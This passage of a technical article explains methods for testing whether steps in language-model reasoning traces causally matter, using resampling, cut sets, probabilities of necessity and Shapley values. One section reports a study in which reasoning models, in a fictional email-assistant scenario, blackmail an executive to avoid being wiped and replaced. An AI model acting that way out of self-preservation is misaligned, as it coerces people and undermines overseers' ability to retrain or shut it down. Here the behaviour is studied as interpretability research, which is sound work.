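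The two sets of scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues regard this as substantial, given the noise in resampling and the different kinds of effect involved. It is still too weak for one method to stand in for the other. (They also used a third method, based on "receiver heads", which are parts of the network that concentrate attention on a few sentences.)

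Position can bias the results because an early sentence has more later text to influence. *OBC-Prune* corrects for this by subtracting the average effect of all preceding sentences from each sentence's score.

Hiding a step, much like deleting it, leaves its content available elsewhere. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) hid steps in addition problems at three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. These steps used a carry, as in "The hundreds place is 2+4+1 (carry)". With the later text held fixed, hiding them affected the model's predictions more in the two later stages than in the first.

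Dalton then kept the step hidden and let each version of the model write the rest itself. Hiding the sentence that used a carry changed the relevant digit only slightly more often than hiding random text. The sentence before it usually stated the carry, so the model could still get it from there. When Dalton hid both sentences, the fully trained model changed that digit significantly more often than it did when random pairs were hidden. For the first-stage version, the increase was within the margin of error. Hiding the pair also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the loss of the carry can't account for all the damage.

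*KisMATH* (2025) hid larger sets of tokens, covering the intermediate results on a whole path to the answer. On GSM8K problems, this significantly increased the model's uncertainty about the answer. Hiding several results at once leaves the model fewer places to recover them from. But it also takes the model further from its normal conditions, which Bogdan and colleagues list as a limitation of attention suppression in general. Random controls like Dalton's help separate the two effects.

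### When removed content comes back

After resampling, the model can simply make the same point a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues call a step's tendency to do this its resilience, and they measure it as follows:

1. Cut the trace at the step and sample a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the original step.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the count, move the cut to that sentence and sample again.
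4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, or when the count reaches a fixed limit.

The final count is the number of rounds the content survived. A passing remark might disappear after one round, while an idea that the problem keeps suggesting could last for many.

The revised importance score, counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts from which the content has disappeared entirely:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

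Tⱼ stands for each sentence from position i to the end. For sentence 13 of the bit-counting trace, a rollout that started with binary digits and switched to decimal ten sentences later would count under the original score but not under the revised one.

### Do stated reasons drive a decision?

Macar and colleagues used these measures on a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is about to wipe and replace the model, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often mentions their own survival. Macar and colleagues asked whether those sentences led to the blackmail.

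The experiment used four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted each response into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation were the least resilient sentences in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Their revised importance was also negligible, at around 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher. The original score had differed little between categories, so excluding the rollouts in which content returned changed the result.

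Plans probably score high partly because of how the measure selects rollouts. When a rollout never mentions a plan to threaten the executive, the model usually does something else, so keeping only those rollouts is close to selecting them by outcome. This selection would also tend to inflate the score for self-preservation if such statements went together with blackmail, but that score stayed near zero, which makes it a more convincing result than the high score for plans.

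Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are after-the-fact rationalizations, but they describe the result as a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation influences current models. Removing a sentence about survival leaves the threat of being wiped in the emails, and the prompt still tells the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The experiment shows that stating the motive made little difference in this scenario, but a motive could still affect the decision without appearing in the text.

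### On-policy and off-policy edits

Macar and colleagues also compared the off-policy edits described earlier with on-policy edits, in which the model writes the new text. For an on-policy edit, they sampled a batch of next sentences from the model and kept those with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

The researchers made both kinds of edit in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, other models, or the same model in a different context. On average, these had almost no effect on how often the model blackmailed or exposed someone. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. Choosing random positions for the edits instead of the most important ones gave similar results.

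The next table covers only the text immediately around each edit. "No effect" means the model continued as if the new sentence weren't there, and "plan shift" means it changed its approach. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment on MATH problems.

| Source of the new sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan shift |
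|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |
| Researchers | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Other models | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones. The rate of plan shifts differed much less, by 2.7 percentage points between resampled sentences and those the researchers wrote. Most of the difference was in how often the model acknowledged the new sentence without changing its plan.

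In conference slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues say that a model may treat off-policy text as an error or as irrelevant, and then ignore or overwrite it. The mathematics results don't fit this explanation neatly, because the model ignored resampled sentences most often and sentences written by the researchers least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on context than a change of strategy does. A prompt such as "is this really the right approach?" makes sense in almost any mathematical argument.

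A weak effect from an inserted sentence may be due to a poor fit with the surrounding text, particularly when the model is deciding how to act. Handwritten edits may not always underestimate an effect, so an experimenter can check by making the same edit both ways on the task in question.

### What does resampling cost?

Resampling lets the model generate its own continuation after a step is removed, so it is the best of these operations for testing whether the model would still have reached an answer. It has three main drawbacks.

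Keeping only rollouts that write a different step can leave only unusual ones. If 97 out of 100 continuations write 419,424 + 6 = 419,430, the other three may contain errors or abandon the method entirely. Their answers may differ from those a capable model would give if it simply lacked that line. Requiring the content to stay absent for the rest of the trace makes the selection even stricter. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each step with all the model's usual continuations, but they can't detect the effect of a step that the model almost always writes.

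Regenerating the text also changes everything after the cut. A replacement for sentence 13 might lead to a different method, a longer trace and new opportunities for error. If the answer changes, we learn that the choice made at sentence 13 was important, but not which later sentence made the difference or whether the model used the words of sentence 13 when writing any of them. Suppressing attention to sentence 13 can help answer the last question, though it puts the model in unfamiliar conditions.

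Finally, the method needs a lot of computation, which Macar and colleagues name as its main limitation. An average trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 rollouts per sentence, it needs about 14,400 rollouts, or roughly 30 million tokens if each rollout regenerates half the trace on average. Attention suppression generates nothing and needs one pass over the existing text per sentence, or about 0.6 million tokens in total. Besides the sampling error in each estimate, studies using rollouts are therefore limited in how many problems they can cover.

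Other designs take less compute. To study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and drew one rollout from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group changed the rate of "yes" decisions. For one résumé, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual reduced that rate by 5.9 percentage points. This method gives a reliable average for a type of sentence, but not a reliable estimate for a particular sentence in a particular trace.

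Even with unlimited rollouts, removing one step at a time could miss an influence spread across many. Macar and colleagues tested for this kind of influence using 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They chose traces in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put progressively longer parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint and drew 100 rollouts at each length. The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was included, and the increase was usually gradual. Removing any single sentence from such a trace would probably have little effect, even though the sentences together led the model to the wrong answer.

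## Is a branch necessary for one solution or for every solution?

If a model stops reaching the right answer when a step is removed, the step may be necessary for every solution to the problem, or only for the solution the model was writing. It may also be necessary only for that model, which might be unable to solve the problem any other way.

### Three kinds of necessity

Let S be the set of all correct solutions to a problem, and treat each solution s as a set of steps. A step x can then be necessary in three senses:

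| x is necessary for | Condition |
|---|---|
| One solution, s | s contains x, and the other steps of s are not a solution without it |
| The solution space | x belongs to every s in S, so it lies in the intersection of all the solutions |
| The model | With x blocked, this model, sampled as it is normally used, almost never reaches the answer |

A careful reader can often check by hand whether a step is necessary for one solution, because the reasoning is already finished. Whether the step is necessary for every solution depends only on the problem. Whether it is necessary for a particular model depends on the model, how much it can write and how the experimenter blocks the step, so a newer model might manage without a step that an older one needed.

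If every solution to a problem includes a step, a model usually needs that step too, provided it must produce a solution to get the answer right. The Game of 24 meets this condition because the answer is the solution, but on a multiple-choice question the model can pick the right option without solving the problem. A model's failure without a step is even weaker evidence that every solution needs it, since the model may be unable to find the solutions that omit it.

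The solutions in S should contain no useless steps. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) gives an example from logic, where an explanation is a set of assumptions that accounts for an observation. Only two explanations, {w, c} and {w, s}, are minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them accounts for the observation. The assumption w is necessary because it is in both. Each of c and s is in only one, so they are "relevant" but not necessary. The assumption r is neither, because it appears only in three larger explanations that are not minimal. An abandoned branch can likewise appear in successful traces without contributing to any solution.

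Testing whether a step is necessary also requires at least one solution. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011) define a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches a goal. They point out that in an unsolvable task every fact is a landmark, because no plan reaches the goal at all. Similarly, if a model never solves a problem even when no step is blocked, it will fail whichever step the experimenter blocks, so every step will look necessary.

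### Cut sets

A cut set is a set of steps, C, that shares at least one step with every solution:

C ∩ s ≠ ∅ for every s in S.

Blocking the whole set therefore leaves no solution. A step that is necessary for the solution space is a cut set on its own.

Mathematicians call the same idea a hitting set, and *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defines a minimal hitting set as one from which no element can be dropped. In automated planning, *The LAMA Planner* (2014) calls it a "disjunctive landmark", a set of facts at least one of which must be true at some point in every plan.

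Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, give an example with no necessary feature. A classifier outputs 1 if at least two of three features equal 1, and in this case all three do. Any two of the features are enough to guarantee the output, so the minimal explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. No feature is necessary because none is in all three explanations. Any two features form a cut set, however, because every explanation contains at least one of them.

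*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* reports that a feature belongs to some minimal explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values would have to change to alter the output. The same mathematics applies to solutions. If a step belongs to at least one solution without useless steps, it also belongs to some minimal cut set, meaning a minimal set of steps whose removal blocks every solution. If an experimenter first blocks the rest of that cut set, the step becomes necessary, even if removing it alone had no effect.

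### Three puzzles

The Game of 24 is small enough to show these differences exactly. We can start with three numbers instead of four.

From 2, 3 and 4, three first moves can lead to 24:

- 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24
- 2 × 4 = 8, then 8 × 3 = 24
- 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 × 2 = 24

Each first move is necessary for its own solution, because the second line of working uses its result, but the problem can be solved without any one of them. If an experimenter removes the branch that begins with 2 × 3, two other branches still work. The three first moves together form a cut set, meaning that removing all of them blocks every solution. Removing only two would leave a solution open.

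In a strict tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so two routes to the same numbers lead to two separate nodes. Each solution is a single path from the root to a leaf. If two solutions share a node, they also share every node above it, so the nodes common to all solutions form one path from the root to the point where the solutions diverge. When two different first moves can succeed, the solutions diverge at the root, and no later node can be necessary for the solution space. Even the final 24 isn't a necessary node here, because it appears in the tree as three separate leaves.

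The only way to make 24 from 1, 4 and 5 is to start with 5 + 1 = 6 and then multiply by 4. The first move is therefore necessary for every solution, however capable the model is.

One solution for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A player can work out either bracket first, so the tree contains this solution twice, once in the branch that begins with 13 − 9 = 4 and once in the branch that begins with 10 − 4 = 6. If an experimenter removes one branch, the other still contains the complete solution, so neither branch is necessary for it. Both subtractions are necessary for it, though. For example, a player who can never subtract 9 from 13 can't write this solution in either order.

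### When are two solutions the same?

The last puzzle has another solution, 4 × (9 + 10 − 13), and it isn't always possible to tell the two apart. Suppose a trace reads:

1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.

There are two 4s after line 1, and the text is the same whichever one line 2 uses. If line 2 uses the original 4, the model has written (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). If it uses the new one, the model has written 4 × (10 − (13 − 9)), which is a rearrangement of the other solution.

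Under the rules that gave 1,152 complete sequences of moves earlier, five sequences solve this puzzle, counting the two 4s separately. They begin with four different moves: 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 9 + 10 and 13 − 10. In the strict tree, no first move is necessary for the solution space, so an experimenter who can block only first moves has to block all four to remove every solution. All five sequences reach the pair 4 and 6 just before the final multiplication. If the experimenter merges equal states into one node, that pair is necessary for the whole solution space, and blocking it alone removes every solution.

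| Numbers | First moves that can succeed | In every solution, strict tree | In every solution, equal states merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 × 3, 2 × 4, 3 × 4 | Only the start | The start and 24 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 5 + 1 | The start, the pair 4 and 6, and 24 | The same |
| 4, 9, 10, 13 | 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 9 + 10, 13 − 10 | Only the start | The start, the pair 4 and 6, and 24 |

Whether a step is necessary also depends on how we describe it. In the last puzzle, the result 6 is necessary for the solution space because all five sequences contain it, but the operation 10 − 4 = 6 is not, because a player can also get 6 as 19 − 13 or 9 − 3. A mathematician might say that 2, 3 and 4 have only one solution, the product 2 × 3 × 4, which a player can work out in any order. On that view, 2 × 3 = 6 isn't necessary even for that one solution.

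The right description depends on the purpose. Cutting a passage from one place in a trace is like removing a node from a strict tree, because the model can still reach the same result by another route. Blocking a result wherever it appears is like removing a merged state. Counterfactual importance and its stricter version differ in roughly this way, so a step could correctly score low on the first and high on the second.

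### Two probabilities of necessity

For most problems, researchers have only a sample of traces, not every solution, so they have to work with probabilities. They use the term "probability of necessity" for two different quantities.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, defined one of them. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as

PN = P(Y₍ₓ′₎ = false | X = true, Y = true).

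Here, X is whether the trace contains the step, Y is whether the answer is correct, and Y₍ₓ′₎ is whether the answer would have been correct without the step. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore the probability that a correct answer from a trace containing the step would have been incorrect without that step.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define theirs as

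PN = P(step present | correct answer),

or the share of successes that contain the step. They compare it to recall, which is the share of true cases that a test detects.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a model solves a problem in 100 traces and uses a certain lemma, or intermediate result, in 70 of them. In each of those 70 traces, an experimenter blocks the lemma and lets the model continue. It still succeeds in 65. Pearl's measure is 5/70, or about 0.07, while Watson and colleagues' is 70/100, or 0.70. The model often uses the lemma but can usually solve the problem without it.

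The opposite pattern is also possible. If only ten of the 100 traces use an unusual substitution and nine of those ten fail without it, Pearl's measure is 0.90 and the other measure is 0.10. Most of those ten traces depended on the substitution, but the other 90 show that the problem doesn't require it.

If we could apply Watson and colleagues' measure to every solution in S, a value of 1 would mean that the step is necessary for the solution space. A value of 1 on a sample of traces means much less, because a model might begin every trace by restating the question, and the restatement would score 1 even if removing it made no difference. Pearl's measure avoids this problem because it depends on what happens without the step. It comes closer to measuring whether the step is necessary for the model, but it covers only the successes in which the model used the step, and even a value of 1 wouldn't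 rule out a solution that omits the step and that the model doesn't produce.

Watson and colleagues show that, in their framework, Pearl's probability of necessity measures sufficiency, meaning how reliably the absence of the step leads to failure. They add that Pearl has no equivalent of their own measure of necessity. Some methods for shortening traces select steps by their probability of necessity, so readers need to know which definition each method uses.

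### What would have happened without the step?

Pearl's measure is hard to apply outside the invented example because nobody can observe the same attempt both with and without the lemma. Tian and Pearl show that success rates alone generally don't determine the probability of necessity, but they do put bounds on it.

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns attempts to include or omit a step, and the model succeeds in 90 percent of attempts with the step and 80 percent without it. Out of 100 attempts, 90 would succeed with the step and 20 would fail without it. At most, all 20 of those would succeed with the step, so the step is necessary for at most 20/90 of the successes, or about 0.22. Only ten attempts would fail with the step, so at least ten of the 20 would succeed with it, which gives a minimum of 10/90, or about 0.11.

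The minimum is the exact value if removing the step never turns a failure into a success, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This assumption is doubtful for reasoning traces, because removing a misleading step can help.

Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get a single value for the probability of necessity by assuming instead that the outcomes with and without the step are independent once the relevant circumstances are fixed. An attempt's success with the step is then no evidence about how it would have gone without it, so the probability of necessity equals the failure rate without the step, which is 0.20 in this example.

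Rollouts fit this assumption fairly well if they all start from the same text, because the model samples afresh each time. The 5/70 in the lemma example is therefore best read as the chance that a new attempt without the lemma would fail. It doesn't identify which of the original 70 traces depended on the lemma. Galhotra and Halpern warn that independence can fail when a hidden factor affects both outcomes. Mixing rollouts from easy and hard problems would introduce such a factor, because success with the step would suggest that the problem was easy.

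A step's necessity also depends on what replaces it. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, define necessity as one minus the probability of the effect when any other candidate cause occurs instead, and they stress that this requires a stated distribution over the alternatives. Suppose the alternatives to a lemma are a direct calculation, which succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a guess, which succeeds 10 percent of the time. If both are equally likely, the lemma's necessity is 0.50. If the model chooses the calculation nine times out of ten, its success rate without the lemma is 82 percent and the necessity falls to 0.18. Resampling uses the model's own distribution, while an experimenter who writes the replacements by hand uses a different one, perhaps unintentionally.

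Selecting traces that happen to lack a step is also different from blocking it. Genewein, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, describe both operations on trees whose edges carry probabilities. Selecting, or conditioning, discards the unwanted paths and rescales everything that remains, including choices made earlier in the tree. Blocking, or intervening, changes only the choices immediately before the unwanted event. (They also use the term "min-cut", but for the fewest nodes that settle whether an event happens. This includes nodes where it becomes certain not to happen, so it isn't a cut set in the sense used here.)

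For example, suppose a model chooses algebra 60 percent of the time and geometry 40 percent. Nine out of ten algebra attempts use a lemma, and those without it succeed only 20 percent of the time. Geometry never uses the lemma and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 40 geometry attempts and 6 algebra attempts don't use the lemma, and about 72 percent of those 46 succeed. If an experimenter instead blocks the lemma after the model chooses a method, 60 percent of attempts still use algebra, and the overall success rate is 44 percent. Looking only at traces without the lemma would therefore greatly understate its importance.

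### Why sampling can refute necessity but not prove it

One correct solution without a step shows that solving the problem doesn't require that step. In the earlier triangle problem, with sides 13, 14 and 15, the trace found the inscribed circle's radius by dividing the area by half the perimeter. Even if all of 1,000 rollouts did the same, that wouldn't prove that every solution has to use the area.

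However, we can place the side of length 14 along the horizontal axis, with the side of length 13 starting at the origin. The center of the circle is then at (x, r), where r is the radius, and it must also be a distance r from each of the other two sides. This gives x = 1.5r for one side and x = 14 − 2r for the other, so r = 4. This solution uses neither the area nor half the perimeter, so both claims of necessity are false, even if a model would rarely write it.

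The alternative has to be a correct solution, not just a correct answer. A rollout that gives 4 because the model remembers this triangle shows that the model didn't need the area, but it isn't a derivation. The alternative also has to avoid the step in every form, so the experimenter's definition of the step matters.

If no rollout succeeds without a step, that doesn't show that every solution needs it. Suppose the model could avoid the step by using coordinates, but would do so in only one rollout out of 10,000. A sample of 100 rollouts would miss this method 99 percent of the time, and a sample of 10,000 would still miss it about 37 percent of the time. If the model doesn't know the method at all, more sampling won't find it. The experimenter can use the failures to put an upper limit on the model's success rate without the step, but not on the number of solutions that exist.

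Hoffmann and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a planning program. The task is to travel from city A to city D, either through E or by a longer route through B and C. Their program looks for landmarks by working backwards from the goal through the earliest ways of reaching it. It finds the road from E to D first, so it proposes E as a landmark. A second stage then removes every action that leads to E and checks whether D is still reachable. The route through B and C still works, so the program rejects E. A language model that always took the shorter route would also make E look necessary, and sampling more rollouts would not correct this without a similar check.

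### Where necessity can be proved

Proving that a step is necessary for every solution requires showing that no solution remains once the step is blocked. Huang and colleagues prove that a single test can establish this kind of necessity for a feature of a classifier. The test fixes all the other features at their original values and checks whether they guarantee the output. If they don't, the feature is necessary. One test is enough because it covers every possible value of the remaining feature. Finding out whether a feature belongs to at least one minimal explanation can be much harder. For some classifiers whose features are easy to test for necessity, Huang and colleagues show that this question is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

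The equivalent for a reasoning problem is to block the step and use a method that is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists. This is possible for a few kinds of task, including those where ARBOR can check whether a correct solution is still reachable.

Small, finite games are the simplest places to test whether a step is necessary for every solution. A computer can go through all 1,152 sequences in a four-number Game of 24 almost instantly, delete those that contain a given step, and see whether any of the rest reach 24. Longer versions of Countdown allow the same check but require more computation.

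Planning problems are harder. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and it may take impractically long. Their program therefore checks an easier version of the task, in which facts never stop being true. If the goal can't be reached without the fact in the easier version, it can't be reached without it in the original either, so the fact is a landmark. If the goal can be reached, the check is inconclusive. The check can therefore prove that a fact is necessary but not that it is unnecessary, which is the opposite of sampling's weakness. An experimenter could use both methods, with rollouts to search for an alternative solution and the planner to search for a proof of necessity.

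For problems that translate into logical formulas, a program called a SAT solver can determine whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. The values that are the same in every satisfying assignment make up the formula's backbone. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013) describes a simple test that adds the statement X to the formula, then adds "not X" instead, and checks whether each version has a solution. If exactly one does, X is in the backbone. The test takes at most two solver calls per variable and works at a large scale. *A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems* (Cambelo, Heradio and colleagues, 2026) tested backbone programs on 2,371 formulas describing the options in real software, the largest with 186,059 variables.

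The same method can show what is necessary within a branch. Cambelo and colleagues give an example from BusyBox, a set of small Linux tools. If a user chooses to build it as a static program, four other options become impossible, two of them only because they depend on a third. These restrictions follow from the user's choice and don't apply to BusyBox in general. Similarly, 6 × 4 is unavoidable once the model has multiplied 2 by 3 and kept to that branch, although 2, 3 and 4 can be solved without it.

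However, a backbone contains facts about the finished solution, not about how someone found it. Each ZebraLogic puzzle has only one solution, so every fact in that solution is in the backbone. If Bob lives in the fifth house, everyone who solves the puzzle correctly will place him there, but one solver might deduce it at the start and another might fill it in last. To show that every derivation depends on placing Bob early, S would have to be the set of valid derivations instead of the much smaller set of completed grids.

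In open-ended mathematics, researchers usually can't list all the correct proofs. Even defining the set would require deciding which theorems a proof may assume and when two proofs are the same. Researchers can still show that a lemma is unnecessary by finding a proof without it. If they find none, the evidence supports a claim about the model or the particular proof it wrote, but not about every proof that exists.

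## Why can a branch that did real work show no effect when removed?

Removing a branch that produced a model's answer may not change the answer, because the model can reach it another way. In the earlier puzzle with 2, 3 and 4, a model blocked from using 2 × 3 can still reach 24 through 2 × 4. The unchanged answer shows that the problem doesn't require 2 × 3, but it doesn't show that the branch did nothing in the original run.

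*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that most research on the inner workings of neural networks is open to this mistake, because the usual methods rely on the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis made precise. On this theory, an event E depends on C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. Lewis noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Mueller describes cases where a cause has an effect that doesn't depend on it, and others where dependence doesn't carry through a chain of events. The paper is about neurons and other network components, but the same logic applies to branches of written reasoning.

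### When two branches reach the same answer

In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be strange to say that neither rock broke it. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough for the outcome.

Something similar can happen in the triangle problem from earlier. Suppose the model gets an area of 84 from Heron's formula, then uses the height to calculate the area again and also gets 84. If an experimenter deletes either calculation, the other 84 is still there for the final division. Testing one passage at a time would suggest that neither calculation contributed to the radius, even if the model had taken the area from the text.

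The same problem arises when the effects are small but not zero. In Mueller's example, two neurons both raise the activity of a third, which levels off once either of them is active. Removing just one then has a small effect, so a researcher who keeps only large effects would discard both. Mueller objects to accepting such misses for the sake of a practical method, because some kinds of computation may be more redundant than others and would then be missed more often. In a reasoning trace, a result that the model checks by a second method has two derivations. Deleting one derivation at a time could therefore underrate the importance of the results that the model checked most carefully.

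Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Their effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. Redundancy is easier to find in written reasoning, because a reader can see when a result is derived twice. Li and colleagues' ARBOR traces contained results that Qwen3-8B had derived more than once. However, these derivations are only possible causes, since the model may have used just one of them.

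### When a second route replaces the first

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives slightly earlier and breaks it. Suzy's rock was the cause, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. In cases like this, called preemption, one cause produces the outcome, but a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. The same happens with some backup components inside networks.

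The backup may not appear in a reasoning trace. A model might find the triangle's area from its height and never mention Heron's formula. If an experimenter cuts the trace before the height calculation, excludes that method and samples new continuations, the model may use Heron's formula and get the same radius. The stricter version of counterfactual importance wouldn't correct for this, because it excludes only rollouts in which the removed content returns, and Heron's formula is different content.

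This makes resampling a good test of whether the model needs a branch but a poor test of whether it used one. Mueller writes that simple ablations would find the first cause and miss the backup, which is true when the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If the backup makes up for all of it, removing the first cause doesn't change the final answer either, so the experimenter misses both.

With written reasoning, the experimenter can at least read the rollouts. If most of them switch to Heron's formula after the cut, the height calculation probably contributed to the original answer, and the formula replaced it. If most reach the answer without replacing the calculation, the removed branch more likely contributed nothing.

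### When a mistake leads to the right answer

Mueller's other main problem is that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

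A reasoning trace can have the same structure. Suppose a model that already knows the triangle's area is 84 writes:

1. The sides add up to 40, so half the perimeter is 20.
2. The radius is 84 / 20 = 4.2.
3. That looks odd, so let me add the sides again. They make 42, so half the perimeter is 21.
4. The radius is 84 / 21 = 4.

The mistake in line 1 corresponds to the boulder. Without it, the model wouldn't have made the check in line 3, and without the check, it would have answered 4.2. But if it had added the sides correctly, it would still have answered 4. The mistake strongly affects the check and the check strongly affects the answer, so multiplying the effects along the chain would wrongly suggest that the mistake was essential to getting the answer right.

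The check in line 3 matters only because line 1 contains a mistake. If an experimenter removes the check, the wrong number stays in the text, but correcting line 1 removes both the wrong number and the need for a check.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that dependence passes along a chain from A through B to C. Every value B can take must result from some value of A, and B must lie on every causal path from A to C. The trace fails the second condition because the wrong half-perimeter affects the answer both through the check and directly, as the number the model divides by.

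The second condition often fails in a reasoning trace because each step can draw on all the earlier ones. If five steps lie between two others, there are 2^5 = 32 possible paths connecting those two. An outside search program can reduce the number of paths. For example, if it gives the model only the numbers remaining in a Game of 24, earlier moves can affect later ones only through those numbers.

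Mueller uses Pythia 70M, a small language model, to illustrate the practical problem. Earlier researchers had looked for the components that let it continue a numbered list, and kept those that affected the output. One of these components responded to sequences in general, but their diagram didn't show what activated it. Mueller instead searched for whatever affected that component and found a chain of simpler ones, which detected individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. The search also found components that detect citations, which may reflect only the texts used in the test.

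Mueller advises keeping some of these local links but not assuming that their effects reach the output. For reasoning traces, this means measuring a step's effect on later steps separately from its effect on the answer. In the triangle example, both measurements of the mistake would be correct, even though one is large and the other is zero.

### A worked example with three branches

The size of a branch's effect also depends on which other branches are available. Suppose a model always begins a problem with one of three approaches (the numbers are invented):

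| Branch | Probability of choosing it | Success rate within it | Contribution to overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate is 0.54 + 0.24 + 0 = 0.78.

An experimenter now blocks one branch at a time, and the model chooses between the other two in the same proportions as before:

- Without A, it chooses B 75 percent of the time and C 25 percent, so it succeeds at a rate of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60.
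- Without B, it chooses A six times out of seven, so the rate is 6/7 × 0.9 = 0.771.
- Without C, it chooses A two times out of three and B the rest, so the rate is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.867.

Removing B lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point, even though about 31 percent of the original successes came through B. Six-sevenths of the attempts that would have used B now use A, which works slightly better. The rest use C and fail, so the gain and the loss almost cancel out.

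If the experimenter removes both A and B, only C is left and the success rate is zero, so A and B are a cut set. Removing B makes almost no difference while A is available, but if A is already gone, removing B lowers the rate from 0.60 to zero.

The result also depends on what happens to the attempts that would have used the removed branch. If a program ends an attempt whenever the model chooses A, that 60 percent of attempts fails and the success rate falls to 0.24. The drop shows how many successes came through A. Redistributing A's probability to B and C instead gives a success rate of 0.60, which shows how well the model could do without A. This estimate assumes that the model would still choose B three times as often as C, which a real model without A might not do.

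The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, takes account of all the combinations. It starts with no branches, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the success rate. It then averages each branch's contribution over all possible orders. If we set the success rate with no branches to zero and redistribute probabilities as before, the results for B are:

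| Order of adding | Success before B | Success after B | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.900 | 0.867 | −0.033 |
| A, C, B | 0.771 | 0.780 | 0.009 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| C, A, B | 0.771 | 0.780 | 0.009 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

B's contribution averages about 0.364 across the orders. B adds almost nothing once A is present, but it adds a lot in the three orders where it comes before A. Removing B from the full set measures only its contribution when it comes last, which is 0.009.

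The same branches therefore receive quite different scores:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after removal, probability redistributed | 0.180 | 0.009 | −0.087 |
| Drop after removal, probability lost | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Success with this branch alone | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.500 | 0.364 | −0.084 |

C has a negative Shapley value because it takes attempts away from branches that work. The three values add up to the overall success rate of 0.78. If probability is lost instead of redistributed, the branches no longer affect one another, and the Shapley values equal the drops in the second row.

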